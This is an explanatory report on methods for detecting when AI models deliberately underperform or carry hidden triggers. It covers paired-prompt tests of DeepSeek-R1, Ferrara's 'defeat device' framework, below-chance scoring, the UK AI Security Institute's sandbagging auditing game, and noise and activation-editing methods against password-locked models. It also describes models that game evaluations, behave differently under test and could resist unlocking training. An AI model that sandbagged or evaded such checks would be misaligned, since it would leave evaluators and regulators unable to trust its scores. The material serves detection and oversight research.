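The drop could have other causes. The suspect model may be less capable on the topic because it saw less training text about it, or the comparison model may be unusually good at it. A bug might affect only requests that contain certain words. If the comparison model's provider has a similar rule, both scores will fall and the calculation will underestimate the drop. Using several comparison models from different developers would reduce the risk of underestimating it. The best comparison is the suspect model itself, running on the tester's own computer without the provider's software, but this requires public weights.

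Repeating the test over time can help rule out inability. If the excess drop appears from one day to the next, something in the service has changed. Testers can also change the topic gradually. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), researchers in AI safety could not tell whether their work would set off the Fable 5 rule. A series of prompts moving from ordinary software towards training large models could have shown roughly where the answers got worse. A sudden drop would fit a filter better than a gap in the model's knowledge, although a bug could also cause one.

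A small average drop can come from a rule that has a larger effect on some of the prompts. If a filter detects only half the prompts on its topic and lowers the success rate on those by 20 points, the average falls by only 10. Testing several paraphrases of each task may show that the failures are concentrated in certain wordings.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a large test of this kind in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. It suspected that politically sensitive details in a prompt made DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, write less secure code. CrowdStrike ran the public weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

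The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in 10 areas of security. They kept each task the same and added details to the system prompt, for example that the code was for a financial institution or that the customer was based in Taiwan. They used 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with no added details. The model received every combination of task and system prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model rated how vulnerable each program was from 1 to 5. To check these ratings, a person rated 85 randomly chosen answers, and the automatic judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

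DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt had no added details, and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code for prompts that mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

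A better baseline for that example than the 19% is the rate for prompts that mention an industrial control system alone, because the Tibet prompt mentions one too. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gave that rate as 22.8%, relaying earlier figures from the same research that the Washington Post had obtained. If the figures come from the same experiment, adding Tibet raised the rate by 4.4 points, and the industrial control system accounts for the rest of the increase over 19%.

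With 250 answers for each version of the prompt, those rates correspond to 57 and 68 vulnerable programs. If the answers are independent, the difference has a p-value of about 0.26. The comparison with the 19% baseline has a p-value of about 0.03, but among 120 harmless details, about two would look at least that bad by chance. The Tibet example on its own is therefore weak evidence. Tom's Hardware also reports a figure of 42.1% for code requested on behalf of the Islamic State. A rise that large is hard to explain by chance, but the Islamic State is notorious everywhere, so the result is little evidence that Chinese politics sets off the drop.

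Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most extreme results, and noted that it gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other contexts. The design allowed a much stronger analysis. CrowdStrike's list of details fits a grid of 12 contexts and 9 political details (counting "none" as one of each), plus 13 named organisations. The researchers could have averaged the results for Tibet across all 12 contexts, using 3,000 answers instead of 250, and compared that with the average for the same contexts without a political detail.

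CrowdStrike also tested Western models, and Uren cites a baseline of 16% for one of them. But the company did not publish how often the Western models' code was vulnerable when the prompt mentioned Tibet or Uyghurs, so readers can't calculate an excess drop. Its list also didn't include a neutral placebo for Tibet, such as Bhutan. If code for Bhutan were equally insecure, a likelier explanation would be that the model had seen little good software from small or remote places. Tom's Hardware mentions a lack of regional training material as one of several possible causes.

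Refusals complicate the comparison further. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while the Western models almost always wrote it. If the model refuses some types of task more often than others, the remaining programs come from a different mix of tasks than the baseline. A fair comparison would include only tasks that produced code under both prompts and report refusals separately. The refusals are much clearer evidence of a trigger than the security ratings. DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning shows that in some of these cases it had planned the program in detail before refusing. CrowdStrike ran only the model's weights, so the cause of the refusals must be in them.

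CrowdStrike wrote that it lacked the information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggested that training for this purpose might have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad. The worse code could then be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour causes bad behaviour elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

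Others interpreted the findings less cautiously. FDD (2025), a think tank in Washington, treated them as a sign of growing threats from Chinese open models, including cyber espionage. A paired test doesn't reveal intent, so it can't support the claim by a Republican congressman, quoted by Uren, that the findings showed the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security".

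### Ferrara's definition of a defeat device

A paired test can show that a feature of the request changes the quality of the answers. Ferrara proposes a name for one important class of such cases, "defeat device", a term from vehicle-emissions law best known from the Volkswagen scandal. In his definition for AI, a system has a defeat device if some measurable feature of its input, which he calls π, meets three conditions:

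- The feature is a discriminator, meaning that it is more common in tests than in ordinary use, or less common.
- There is a concealed swap. The system behaves differently when the feature is present, and neither the model nor its operator has declared that the feature has this effect.
- There is a gap: by the test's stated criterion, the system does better in tests than in ordinary use.

If φ is the score on that criterion, the third condition is

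E_test[φ] − E_use[φ] ≥ Δ > 0

where E is an average and Δ is the smallest gap that counts. A model that openly refuses a dangerous request has no defeat device, because the change in behaviour is visible. Nor does a model that merely does worse on unfamiliar inputs, unless a particular feature of the input sets off the change.

The definition leaves out intent, so it covers more than its name suggests. The bug that made Claude Code forget its earlier reasoning after an hour of inactivity was a fault, but it appears to have met all three conditions until Anthropic disclosed it. Idle sessions are presumably rarer in tests than in ordinary use, nobody had declared their effect, and the answers got worse. Anthropic intended the Fable 5 rule, but the rule arguably fails the second condition because the system card declared it, even though customers could not see it at work.

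### Varying five triggers in turn

To find out what a defeat device responds to, Ferrara proposes trigger-axis-aware differential probing, or TADP. The tester keeps the task the same, varies five kinds of trigger one at a time, and measures how much the behaviour changes each time. The pairs in the right-hand column are illustrations of how this could work:

| Kind of trigger | What the system responds to | A possible pair |
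|---|---|---|
| Prompt pattern | Words or format of the request | Multiple-choice question or open question |
| Metadata | Information outside the request itself, such as the system prompt or access route | Same request through two access routes |
| Actor identity | Who seems to be asking | Employee of a rival AI company or of a hospital |
| Distribution fingerprint | Resemblance of the inputs to a known test set | Published test questions or newly written equivalents |
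| Oversight signature | Signs of monitoring or evaluation | "This is a test" or "This goes live tonight" |

His example of a metadata trigger is from April 2025, when Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. It briefly reached second place, but Meta released a different version to the public. The website's users, who were comparing anonymous answers, could not tell from the ranking that the versions differed. A tester could have sent the same prompts to both versions and compared the answers.

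TADP produces five numbers, one for each kind of trigger. If all five are small, the system probably doesn't respond to any of the triggers tested. If one is much larger than the rest, that kind of trigger is the one to investigate. The method needs only ordinary access to the model, so outsiders can use it on closed systems. Ferrara describes it as part of a research agenda. He had not tried it on any model when he published the proposal in May 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how often it would raise false alarms or miss a real trigger.

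Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms could be common. GPT-OSS-120B wrote better programs with every user description they tried, so it might show a large number for actor identity even if it had no hidden rule. Each of the five tests would need its own placebo pairs to measure how much a harmless change of the same kind affects the answers.

Ferrara notes that TADP can't find a trigger outside the five categories, and that it shows which kind of feature matters but not the mechanism inside the model. He also expects that some systems may become able to detect the probing. Identifying the kind of trigger also doesn't show whether someone engineered it or it emerged from training. Of the 30 documented cases he collected, Ferrara classes 11 as engineered and 19 as emergent.

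Varying one feature at a time will also miss a trigger that requires two together, such as a certain subject from a certain type of customer. A factorial design, which tests every combination, can find such a trigger. If each of the five features is either present or absent, there are 32 combinations, and running 50 tasks for each takes 1,600 requests. The tester can still estimate the effect of any one feature by comparing the 800 answers with it to the 800 without. To estimate the combined effect of two features, the tester can use the difference-in-differences calculation, with 400 answers in each of the four groups. At success rates around 80%, the standard error of that estimate would be about 4 percentage points.

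## Checking whether a model hides an ability it has

Paired prompts can find a trigger only if the model performs as well as it can on one prompt of each pair. If it underperforms on every version of a task, the tester has no good score to compare with the bad one and must instead compare it with an ability the model has never shown. The problem is most serious in tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. A model that deliberately underperforms on these tests will seem safer than it is, and developers and regulators use the results to decide which safeguards it needs.

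With ordinary access, a tester can search the model's answers for patterns that a model without the ability would not produce. A tester who has the weights can also alter the model and see whether its scores rise.

### Scoring worse than a guesser

Clinical psychologists use symptom validity tests to assess people who may be faking an impairment. Suppose a man claims to have lost his memory in an accident. A psychologist shows him some pictures and later asks him multiple-choice questions about them. If he remembers nothing, he has to guess and will score close to chance. To score far below chance, he must recognise the right answers and avoid them.

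If each of 100 questions has four options, a guesser gets about 25 right. The probability of k or fewer right answers in n guesses is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where p is the chance of guessing one question correctly and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. For 12 right answers out of 100 the probability is about 0.001, so luck is a poor explanation. The score also gives a rough idea of how much the person knows. Someone who knows 52 of the answers, avoids them all and guesses the other 48 would get 12 right on average.

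Checking for below-chance scores rarely flags an honest person, but it misses most fakers. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Below-Chance Blindness* that such scores are rare even among people who fake, so clinicians combine several tests. On a test of 100 four-choice questions, someone who knows 80 answers, gets half of those wrong on purpose and guesses the other 20 will score about 45, well above the 25 expected by chance.

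With a language model, a below-chance score can also come from a fault. If a bug in the marking program shifts every answer by one letter, a model that knows 52 answers and guesses the rest will also get about 12 right. The low score shows that the model knew many of the answers, but not that anything made it avoid them. A tester should therefore read some of the answers before concluding that the model withheld them.

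### Small models told to underperform

Cacioli tried the idea on three small open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of graduate-level questions with ten options each, so guessing would score 10%. One prompt told the models to "deliberately underperform" and answer like a much weaker model. Cacioli predicted in advance that at least 3 of the 12 combinations of model and subject would score significantly below 10%.

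None did. The lowest score was 15.6%, by Llama in law. The results for economics show what happened instead:

| Model | Normal prompt | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |

Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction to underperform, but both could avoid right answers when prompted to pick the option least likely to be correct. Their scores then fell far below the 10% expected by chance in every subject except law, where Qwen scored 12.0% and Phi 8.4%. Each model answered only about 167 questions per subject under this prompt, too few to distinguish 8.4% from chance. Llama followed the instruction to underperform, but mostly by favouring certain letters. It chose E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%, whichever option was correct.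 On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by about 33 points when it was instructed to underperform.

The clustering could have come from the order of the options in MMLU-Pro. Cacioli's second study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), checked this by rotating the options. For example, if the options moved three places, the text at A went to D and the text at B to E, with the last options wrapping round to the start. After the rotation, a model should change its letter if it chooses by content and keep it if it chooses by position.

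Llama's individual answers were ambiguous. After the rotation, it kept the same letter on 37.3% of 2,000 questions, followed the content on 19.7%, and did neither on the rest. The 37.3% fell short of the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as the threshold for saying that the model tracks positions. The overall distribution was much clearer, with Llama choosing E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% after it. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

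The spread of the letters can be measured by the normalised entropy

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i / ln 10

where p_i is the share of answers that use letter i. H is 1 if a model uses all ten letters equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. The instruction to underperform lowered Llama's H from 0.972 to 0.681, while Qwen's hardly moved. A customer could calculate this from the answers alone.

This is thin evidence for a general test. Only one of the three models complied with the instruction, and nobody knows how often other unusual prompts produce the same clustering in a model that isn't underperforming. The size of the effect also varied, with Llama's share of E answers at 32% in the first study and 51% in the second, although both used the same questions and models at temperature zero.

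The 4.3% figure also shows how the symptom validity test can mislead. If most of the right answers were at A, Llama would score well below chance simply because it seldom picks A. The tester therefore has to put the options in random order first. A model that chooses only by position will then score at chance, so a much lower score requires some knowledge of the answers.

Larger models may behave more as the psychologists' logic predicts. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave models of 20 to 70 billion parameters an incentive to answer incorrectly. Llama-3.3-70B then scored 6.5% (calculated from the reported gains) on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options. Someone guessing at random would have less than a one in a million chance of doing that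 badly on even 100 such questions. The prompt encouraged wrong answers, so it was closer to Cacioli's "least likely" prompt than to a request to imitate a weak model. Refusals and garbled answers could also have lowered the score if they were marked wrong.

### Easy questions wrong, hard questions right

A model that underperforms only on some subjects will rarely fall below chance, but its mistakes may be in odd places. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) borrows a method from school testing to look for this. Item response theory estimates the ability θ of each test-taker and the difficulty b of each question from many earlier results. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is

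P = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

A "person-fit" test then measures how unlikely a set of right and wrong answers is for someone of that ability. Missing many easy questions while solving hard ones gives a poor fit.

Person-fit flagged 90% of runs in which a prompt told the model to fail on a chosen topic and 97% of runs in which a trigger set off the failures, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model underperformed on everything, because a model that does evenly worse looks like a weaker model. A second test, which compares the ability estimated from 40 questions with the same model's earlier record, flagged 84% of those runs. Estimated ability typically fell by 1.69 units of θ, which would lower the chance of a right answer from 50% to about 16%. Together the two tests caught 94% to 97% of runs of each type.

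The second test needs a record from an earlier time when the model was not underperforming, and a new model has no such record. False alarms are also a problem if sandbagging is rare. If one model in 100 sandbags, and the tests catch 97% of sandbagging models but also flag 10% of the others, only about 9% of the flagged models will be sandbagging.

### A test for feigned incompetence

In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) work out what an agent's scores should look like if it feigns incompetence in a perfectly rational way. A bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choices between actions with uncertain rewards. In this version, a safety test has 50 tasks. On each task, the agent chooses one of five actions and gets a score from 0 (totally safe) to 90 (extremely dangerous). If its running total reaches a limit h*, the evaluators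 shut it down. Otherwise they release it, and it can act unsupervised for T′ more steps.

The paper assumes that the agent prefers high scores, knows all these rules and plans perfectly. At any point in the test, the value of its best strategy is

v = ν + P · T′ · μ₁

where ν is the expected reward over the rest of the test, P the probability of passing, and μ₁ the average score of the most dangerous action. If T′ is large, the second term dominates, and the agent does best by choosing safer actions until the test is over.

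The statistical test compares two explanations for the observed scores r:

Λ = f₁(r) / f₀(r)

Here f₁ is the probability of those scores if the agent is incompetent and always takes the safest action, and f₀ is their probability if it follows the optimal sandbagging strategy. Each is the product of the probabilities of the individual scores. Sandbagging is the null hypothesis, and the tester rejects it in favour of incompetence if Λ is large enough. A false alarm therefore means judging a sandbagging agent to be incompetent.

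A score of 90 has a probability of 75% under the most dangerous action and 1% under the safest. If a sandbagger would have taken the most dangerous action at that point, a single score of 90 divides Λ by 75. If the sandbagger would have taken the safest action, the score is equally likely under both explanations and Λ doesn't change. When both hypotheses give exact probabilities like these, no test has more power than one based on Λ at the same false-alarm rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

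Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs under each hypothesis. With a lenient limit of 500 points, the test separated sandbagging from incompetence almost perfectly, however long the agent expected to be free afterwards (T′). With a strict limit of 100, it worked reasonably well when T′ was 10 and was almost useless when T′ was 100. A strict limit forces a sandbagger to choose the safest action nearly every time, which is what the incompetent agent does. By the paper's figures, choosing the safest action 50 times adds up to 120 points on average, so even an incompetent agent would often exceed the strict limit.

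Nobody has tried this test on a language model. The tester would have to know the agent's preferences, what scores each action tends to produce, and what the agent believes about the limit and the time after the test. A model of middling ability fits neither hypothesis, but the test would still assign it to one. The strictness of an evaluation also affects how easy sandbagging is to detect, which is the more practical result. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent unaware of how strict the limit is and how much freedom it might have later.

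### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blind trial of detection methods. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and a blue team of the same size had to identify the underperforming ones. The blue team could use a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a trusted reference, but could not compare the five models with each other, because a real auditor may have only one.

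The red team made the sandbagging models by password-locking, which means training a model to do badly unless its input contains a certain password or other cue. Researchers call models built for this kind of study "model organisms". With the password, the model performs to its full ability. In this game, the password had to raise the score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points, and the increase had to be statistically significant under McNemar's test.

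In a trial game with simple models, the blue team had 40 person-hours to identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. It caught one of the two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, in which that model sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes. The team became moderately suspicious of the other after changing the prompt. It accused none of the three benign models.

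The final game was harder. The sandbagging models gave the kinds of wrong answers that a genuinely weaker model gives, and some models had strange but harmless habits. In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations. In the second it had 80 more and could also train the models. These are the probabilities of sandbagging that it gave:

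| Model | What it was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one computer-security task; odd habits | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The team's verdicts were correct only for Oak in the first phase and only for Cedar and Maple in the second. At one point the team wrote that Cedar was the only model fit to be deployed. The team probably exaggerated its probabilities, since winning required giving at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each benign one. But three false accusations out of three are hard to explain that way.

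The most instructive of these mistakes involved Yew, a copy of the trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed, because they expected a model of its size to do better. Auditors and customers who expect too much of a model will mistake inability for withholding.

Prompting caused most of the errors in the first phase. The team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and expected a large improvement only from a model that was holding back. But benign models improved as much or more, and each responded to different prompts, so the team couldn't use the reference model to judge what was normal. Cedar improved less than some of the benign models.

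The team also used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights learned from examples of honest and dishonest statements. A high score suggests deception. Cedar's probe scores were clearly elevated across many tests. But double negatives and repeated answer options also raised the scores, which put both Baobab and Oak under suspicion. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the correct warning about Cedar.

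### Training as a test of ability

Fine-tuning on a single example exposed Cedar. The blue team trained each suspect model except Yew repeatedly on one correct solution written by a stronger model, then repeated the test. It ran out of time to test Yew this way. One worked answer can't teach a model graduate-level physics, so if a model's score on physics questions rises sharply after this training, most of the ability must have been there already.

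The same training would have raised Oak's score on the security task by about 35 points, but the blue team ran out of time to try it. The password added only 13 points, so the gain from training would have greatly overstated how much Oak was holding back. In a tic-tac-toe test, training on one example did teach something new, because the opponent always played the same way and any model that copied the one winning game could win every time.

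Benign models also improved after training. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the trusted reference gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Some of these gains may be luck, because the team kept the version with the largest gain from each training run. But a model may also have an ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out, for instance because it answers in the wrong format. Training removes both this kind of underperformance and sandbagging, so an improvement doesn't show which was present.

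Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the test itself before relying on the scores. An improved score doesn't show why the first one was low. That is acceptable for a regulator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, but it is a serious gap for anyone trying to determine whether the model withheld its ability deliberately. The training also changes only the model's weights. If a provider's filter or system prompt causes the poor answers, the model will do well without them even before this training, which points to the service rather than the model as the cause.

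The training examples have to come from the right task. Cedar improved on many tasks after training on one, but Oak, which underperformed on a single task, didn't improve on that task after training on others. Training models to stop refusing harmful requests worked in some earlier studies but didn't bring out any hidden ability here.

For the hardest tasks, nobody may be able to write a correct example or mark the answers reliably. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested training by a weaker supervisor on mathematics, science and programming problems. The model was first fine-tuned on the supervisor's imperfect solutions, then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that the supervisor rates highly. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models*,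 the combination recovered 88% to 99% of full performance, even when the supervisor was a model with only 8 billion parameters.

Neither step was reliable alone. Without the first, the model hardly ever tried a correct answer, so the second step had almost nothing to strengthen, or the model learned to please the supervisor without solving the problem. The abstract adds that the model must not be able to tell training from deployment. If it can, it may perform well during training and underperform again afterwards.

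### Noise injection and later methods

Another idea, from 2024, is to add random noise to a model's weights. Each weight w becomes

w′ = w + ε

where ε is a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Noise usually makes a model worse. But if the mechanism that suppresses an ability is more fragile than the ability itself, a little noise may disrupt the suppression first, and the score will rise. Early experiments found such increases in models that researchers had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag, and proposed them as a warning sign.

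Later results are mixed. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues calculated an improvement ratio, the best score at any noise level divided by the score without noise. In models prompted to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2. In Cedar and Oak, it averaged 1.09 on tasks where they sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Picking the best of several noise levels tends to push the ratio above 1 by chance, so the small difference between these averages is hard to use to tell whether any single model is sandbagging.

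Niyigaba and colleagues compared noise with other methods in November 2026. These are the scores on MMLU, a broad four-option test, for models that a prompt had told to underperform:

| Model | No intervention | Noise | LoRA fine-tuning | Trained edits to selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 33% | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 56% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 46% | 60% | 64% |
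| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 41% | 74% | 77% |

The last column is for the paper's own method. It looks for attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) whose activity becomes less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperforms. It then trains a few new parameters for those heads only.

Adding noise worked much less well on models with an ability lock trained into their weights. Two password-locked versions of Mistral scored about 15% with noise. Two "circuit-broken" versions, whose internal representations change throughout a band of layers when the password is missing, scored about 0%. The noise probably left them unable to give a valid answer. Showing the password-locked versions five solved examples in the prompt raised their scores to 58% and 51%, whereas fine-tuning all the weights gave only 28% and 18%. In the auditing game, by contrast, prompting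 failed and fine-tuning worked. The method that works seems to depend on how the researchers built the lock.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, restore ability without any training. They find a direction v in the same way as a steering vector, by comparing a small model's average activations with its lock on and off, and scale it to length 1. At one layer they then replace the activations h with

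h′ = h + (t − h·v) v

where h·v measures how far h points along v, and t is the average of that measure when the lock is off. In 28 of 33 runs, this single edit restored the ability, and the median recovery was 96% of the lost accuracy. The layer matters. If the edit comes too early, later layers write the signal to underperform again, and if it comes too late, the model has already settled on its answer. On circuit-broken models the edit failed at every layer.

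This explains how some locks work, but it is less useful for finding one. To calculate v, an auditor needs examples of the same model with the lock off, and an auditor who can produce those doesn't need to search for a hidden ability.

### From built models to real ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that researchers instructed or trained to underperform. The researchers can test their methods because they already know which models are withholding, but the detection rates may not carry over to a model that withholds an ability because of its own objective. Researchers have seen models underperform without an explicit instruction, but only in scenarios they set up for the purpose.

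Real sandbagging could be easier or harder to detect. A locked model underperforms automatically, whereas a model that has to work out when to hold back might do so in its written reasoning, where a monitor could find it. But Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with goals of its own might resist training that easily unlocks a password-locked model. Their two games involved ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate a detection rate even for locked models. Both sandbagging models in the final game also came from the same original model.

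This uncertainty matters most when prompting, fine-tuning and noise all fail to raise a low score. That result makes inability more likely, but how much more likely depends on how often those methods would succeed on a model that was sandbagging. Researchers have no collection of such models on which to measure that. A model that concealed an ability perfectly would leave no trace of it in its answers.

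## What was learned from catching throttled networks, phones and engines

Nearly all confirmed cases of withholding in language models were either built by researchers for an experiment or disclosed by a provider. In other industries, outsiders have caught an internet provider breaking off its customers' file transfers, phone carriers slowing down video, Apple slowing down old iPhones and Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests. Most of these companies later admitted or openly advertised the practice, so one can compare what the outsiders measured with what the companies were actually doing.

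### Comcast and BitTorrent, 2007

BitTorrent is a system for sharing large files, in which each user's computer downloads pieces of a file from many other users and uploads pieces in return. Early in 2007 Robb Topolski, a former software quality engineer and a customer of the cable company Comcast, noticed that something was interfering with his uploads on two similar systems. By August other customers were describing the same problem on an internet forum. A Comcast spokesman replied, "we don't throttle any traffic", according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2008). (The FCC, or Federal Communications Commission, is the US telecoms regulator.)

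The Associated Press then ran its own test, in which a reporter tried to download the uncopyrighted King James Bible from two computers with Comcast connections, one near Philadelphia and one near San Francisco. Two of three tries failed, and the third transfer started only after ten minutes. The same test on three connections from other companies showed no interference. A third Comcast computer, near Boston, also showed none, but because of an error the reporters had to use a different, more popular file there.

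Six connections are very few for a statistical test. If each of the three other connections was tried once and the provider made no difference, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three troubled tries were on Comcast. This calculation leaves out the Boston computer.

The traffic logs were much better evidence. A computer can end a connection by sending the other a "reset" packet. In the San Francisco transfer, both computers received resets that carried the other's return address, but the logs showed that neither had sent any. Something between them had forged the packets. The reporters also used a Time Warner connection to download a file from a large group of BitTorrent users. More than half the resets it received carried the addresses of Comcast customers, who made up about 20% of US broadband subscribers. If the group had the same mix of providers, Comcast customers appeared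 to send at least four times as many resets per connection, on average, as other users. The real mix is unknown, but Comcast was the only US provider whose customers consistently appeared to send resets.

Comcast changed its account several times. In *Comcast Blocks Some Internet Traffic* (Svensson, 2007), the company first said it "does not block access to any applications". This was true in a narrow sense, because only customers' uploads failed. In November the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published tests that also found forged resets. Comcast then said it interfered only when the network was congested.

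Outsiders could test that explanation, because it implies less interference at quiet times. Topolski tried uploads at all hours and on every day of the week. About 40% of his BitTorrent upload connections ended in a reset whatever the time, and all his uploads on another system, Gnutella, failed. In July 2008 Comcast admitted that its system worked "regardless of the level of overall network congestion". The trigger was the number of file-sharing uploads in an area. This may explain why other tests cited by the FCC, from a German research institute, found that the share of interrupted uploads varied with the time of day, from 20% to 80%. Comcast put the share at about 10%.

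In August 2008 the FCC ruled by three votes to two that Comcast's treatment of BitTorrent traffic was not reasonable network management. It pointed out that the method affected people who used BitTorrent lightly and spared people who used a lot of capacity in other ways, so it was poorly suited to relieving congestion. The order required Comcast to disclose the details within 30 days and to stop by the end of the year, but Comcast noted that it imposed no fine. In 2010 an appeals court cancelled the order because the FCC had overstepped its authority, without ruling on the practice itself, according to Next TV's *D.C. Appeals Court Vacates FCC's BitTorrent Decision*. The reversal made little difference to customers because, according to EFF, Comcast had agreed to stop even before the FCC's order.

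### Glasnost: the same connection with different content

The Associated Press compared connections in different cities, which could have differed in many ways besides the provider. Glasnost, a website where anyone could test their own connection, removed most of these differences. Dischinger, Marcon and colleagues explain in *Glasnost* that it sent two streams of data between the user's computer and a test server. One stream contained BitTorrent messages. The other had packets of the same size in the same order, but filled with random bytes. If the provider recognised BitTorrent by its content and slowed it down, only the first stream would be affected.

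The main difficulty was noise from other traffic on the line. In one case, two identical streams sent one after the other differed in speed by a factor of three. But other traffic can only slow a stream down, so the fastest of several runs is a good estimate of the speed on a clear line. Glasnost ran each stream five times and discarded the test if the median run was more than 20% slower than the fastest. Otherwise, it compared the fastest runs of each kind of stream and reported a difference only if it exceeded 20%. In 302 tests of providers known to treat all traffic alike, about 0.6% wrongly indicated throttling. A threshold of 40% would have avoided these errors, but a provider could then have slowed BitTorrent by a third undetected.

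The full set of tests took 20 minutes, and only 40% of users waited for it to finish. Dischinger and colleagues therefore made a six-minute version with two short runs of each stream, and more than 80% of users stayed to the end. With so few runs, the false-alarm rate rose to 2.8%. Raising the threshold from 20% to 50% reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.7%, but the share of missed cases rose from 0.9% to 1.7%.

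The German provider Kabel Deutschland openly slowed file sharing between 6 p.m. and midnight, which gave the researchers a known case to check against. Glasnost detected the slowdown. It also revealed a side effect the company had not announced. Each packet carries a port number, which identifies the program it is for, and web and e-mail traffic slowed when it used port numbers associated with file sharing.

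More than 350,000 people used Glasnost between March 2008 and September 2009. About 10% of users had a provider that treated BitTorrent differently, usually all day and not just at peak hours. The site closed by February 2017 because it relied on Java applets, an outdated browser technology.

### Wehe and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

Wehe, a phone app, applies the same idea to video, music and calls. Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices*, recorded the traffic of seven apps, including YouTube, Netflix and Skype. The phone replays a recording to and from a Wehe server, then replays it with every 0 changed to a 1 and every 1 to a 0. Packet sizes and timing stay the same, but equipment that searches the traffic for a name such as "YouTube" no longer finds it. Wehe doesn't use random bytes because earlier research had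 found that they could themselves trigger special treatment.

Wehe measures the speed at least 100 times during each replay and compares the two sets of measurements with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F(x) be the share of measurements from the original replay that are at or below a speed x, and G(x) the same share for the scrambled one. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|, over all speeds x

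Suppose the original replay gives speeds of 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 and 8 megabits per second (Mbps), and the scrambled one gives 1.3, 4, 6, 9 and 12:

| Speed x (Mbps) | F(x), original | G(x), scrambled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 1.7 | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| 6 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 8 | 100% | 60% | 40 points |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The largest gap is 60 points, so D is 0.6. With only five measurements on each side, chance produces a gap at least that large about 36% of the time. With 100 on each side, it would do so less than once in a billion, and a gap of about 19 points would be enough for a p-value of 5%. The test doesn't assume that the speeds follow a bell curve, and it can detect a change in their spread even if the average stays the same.

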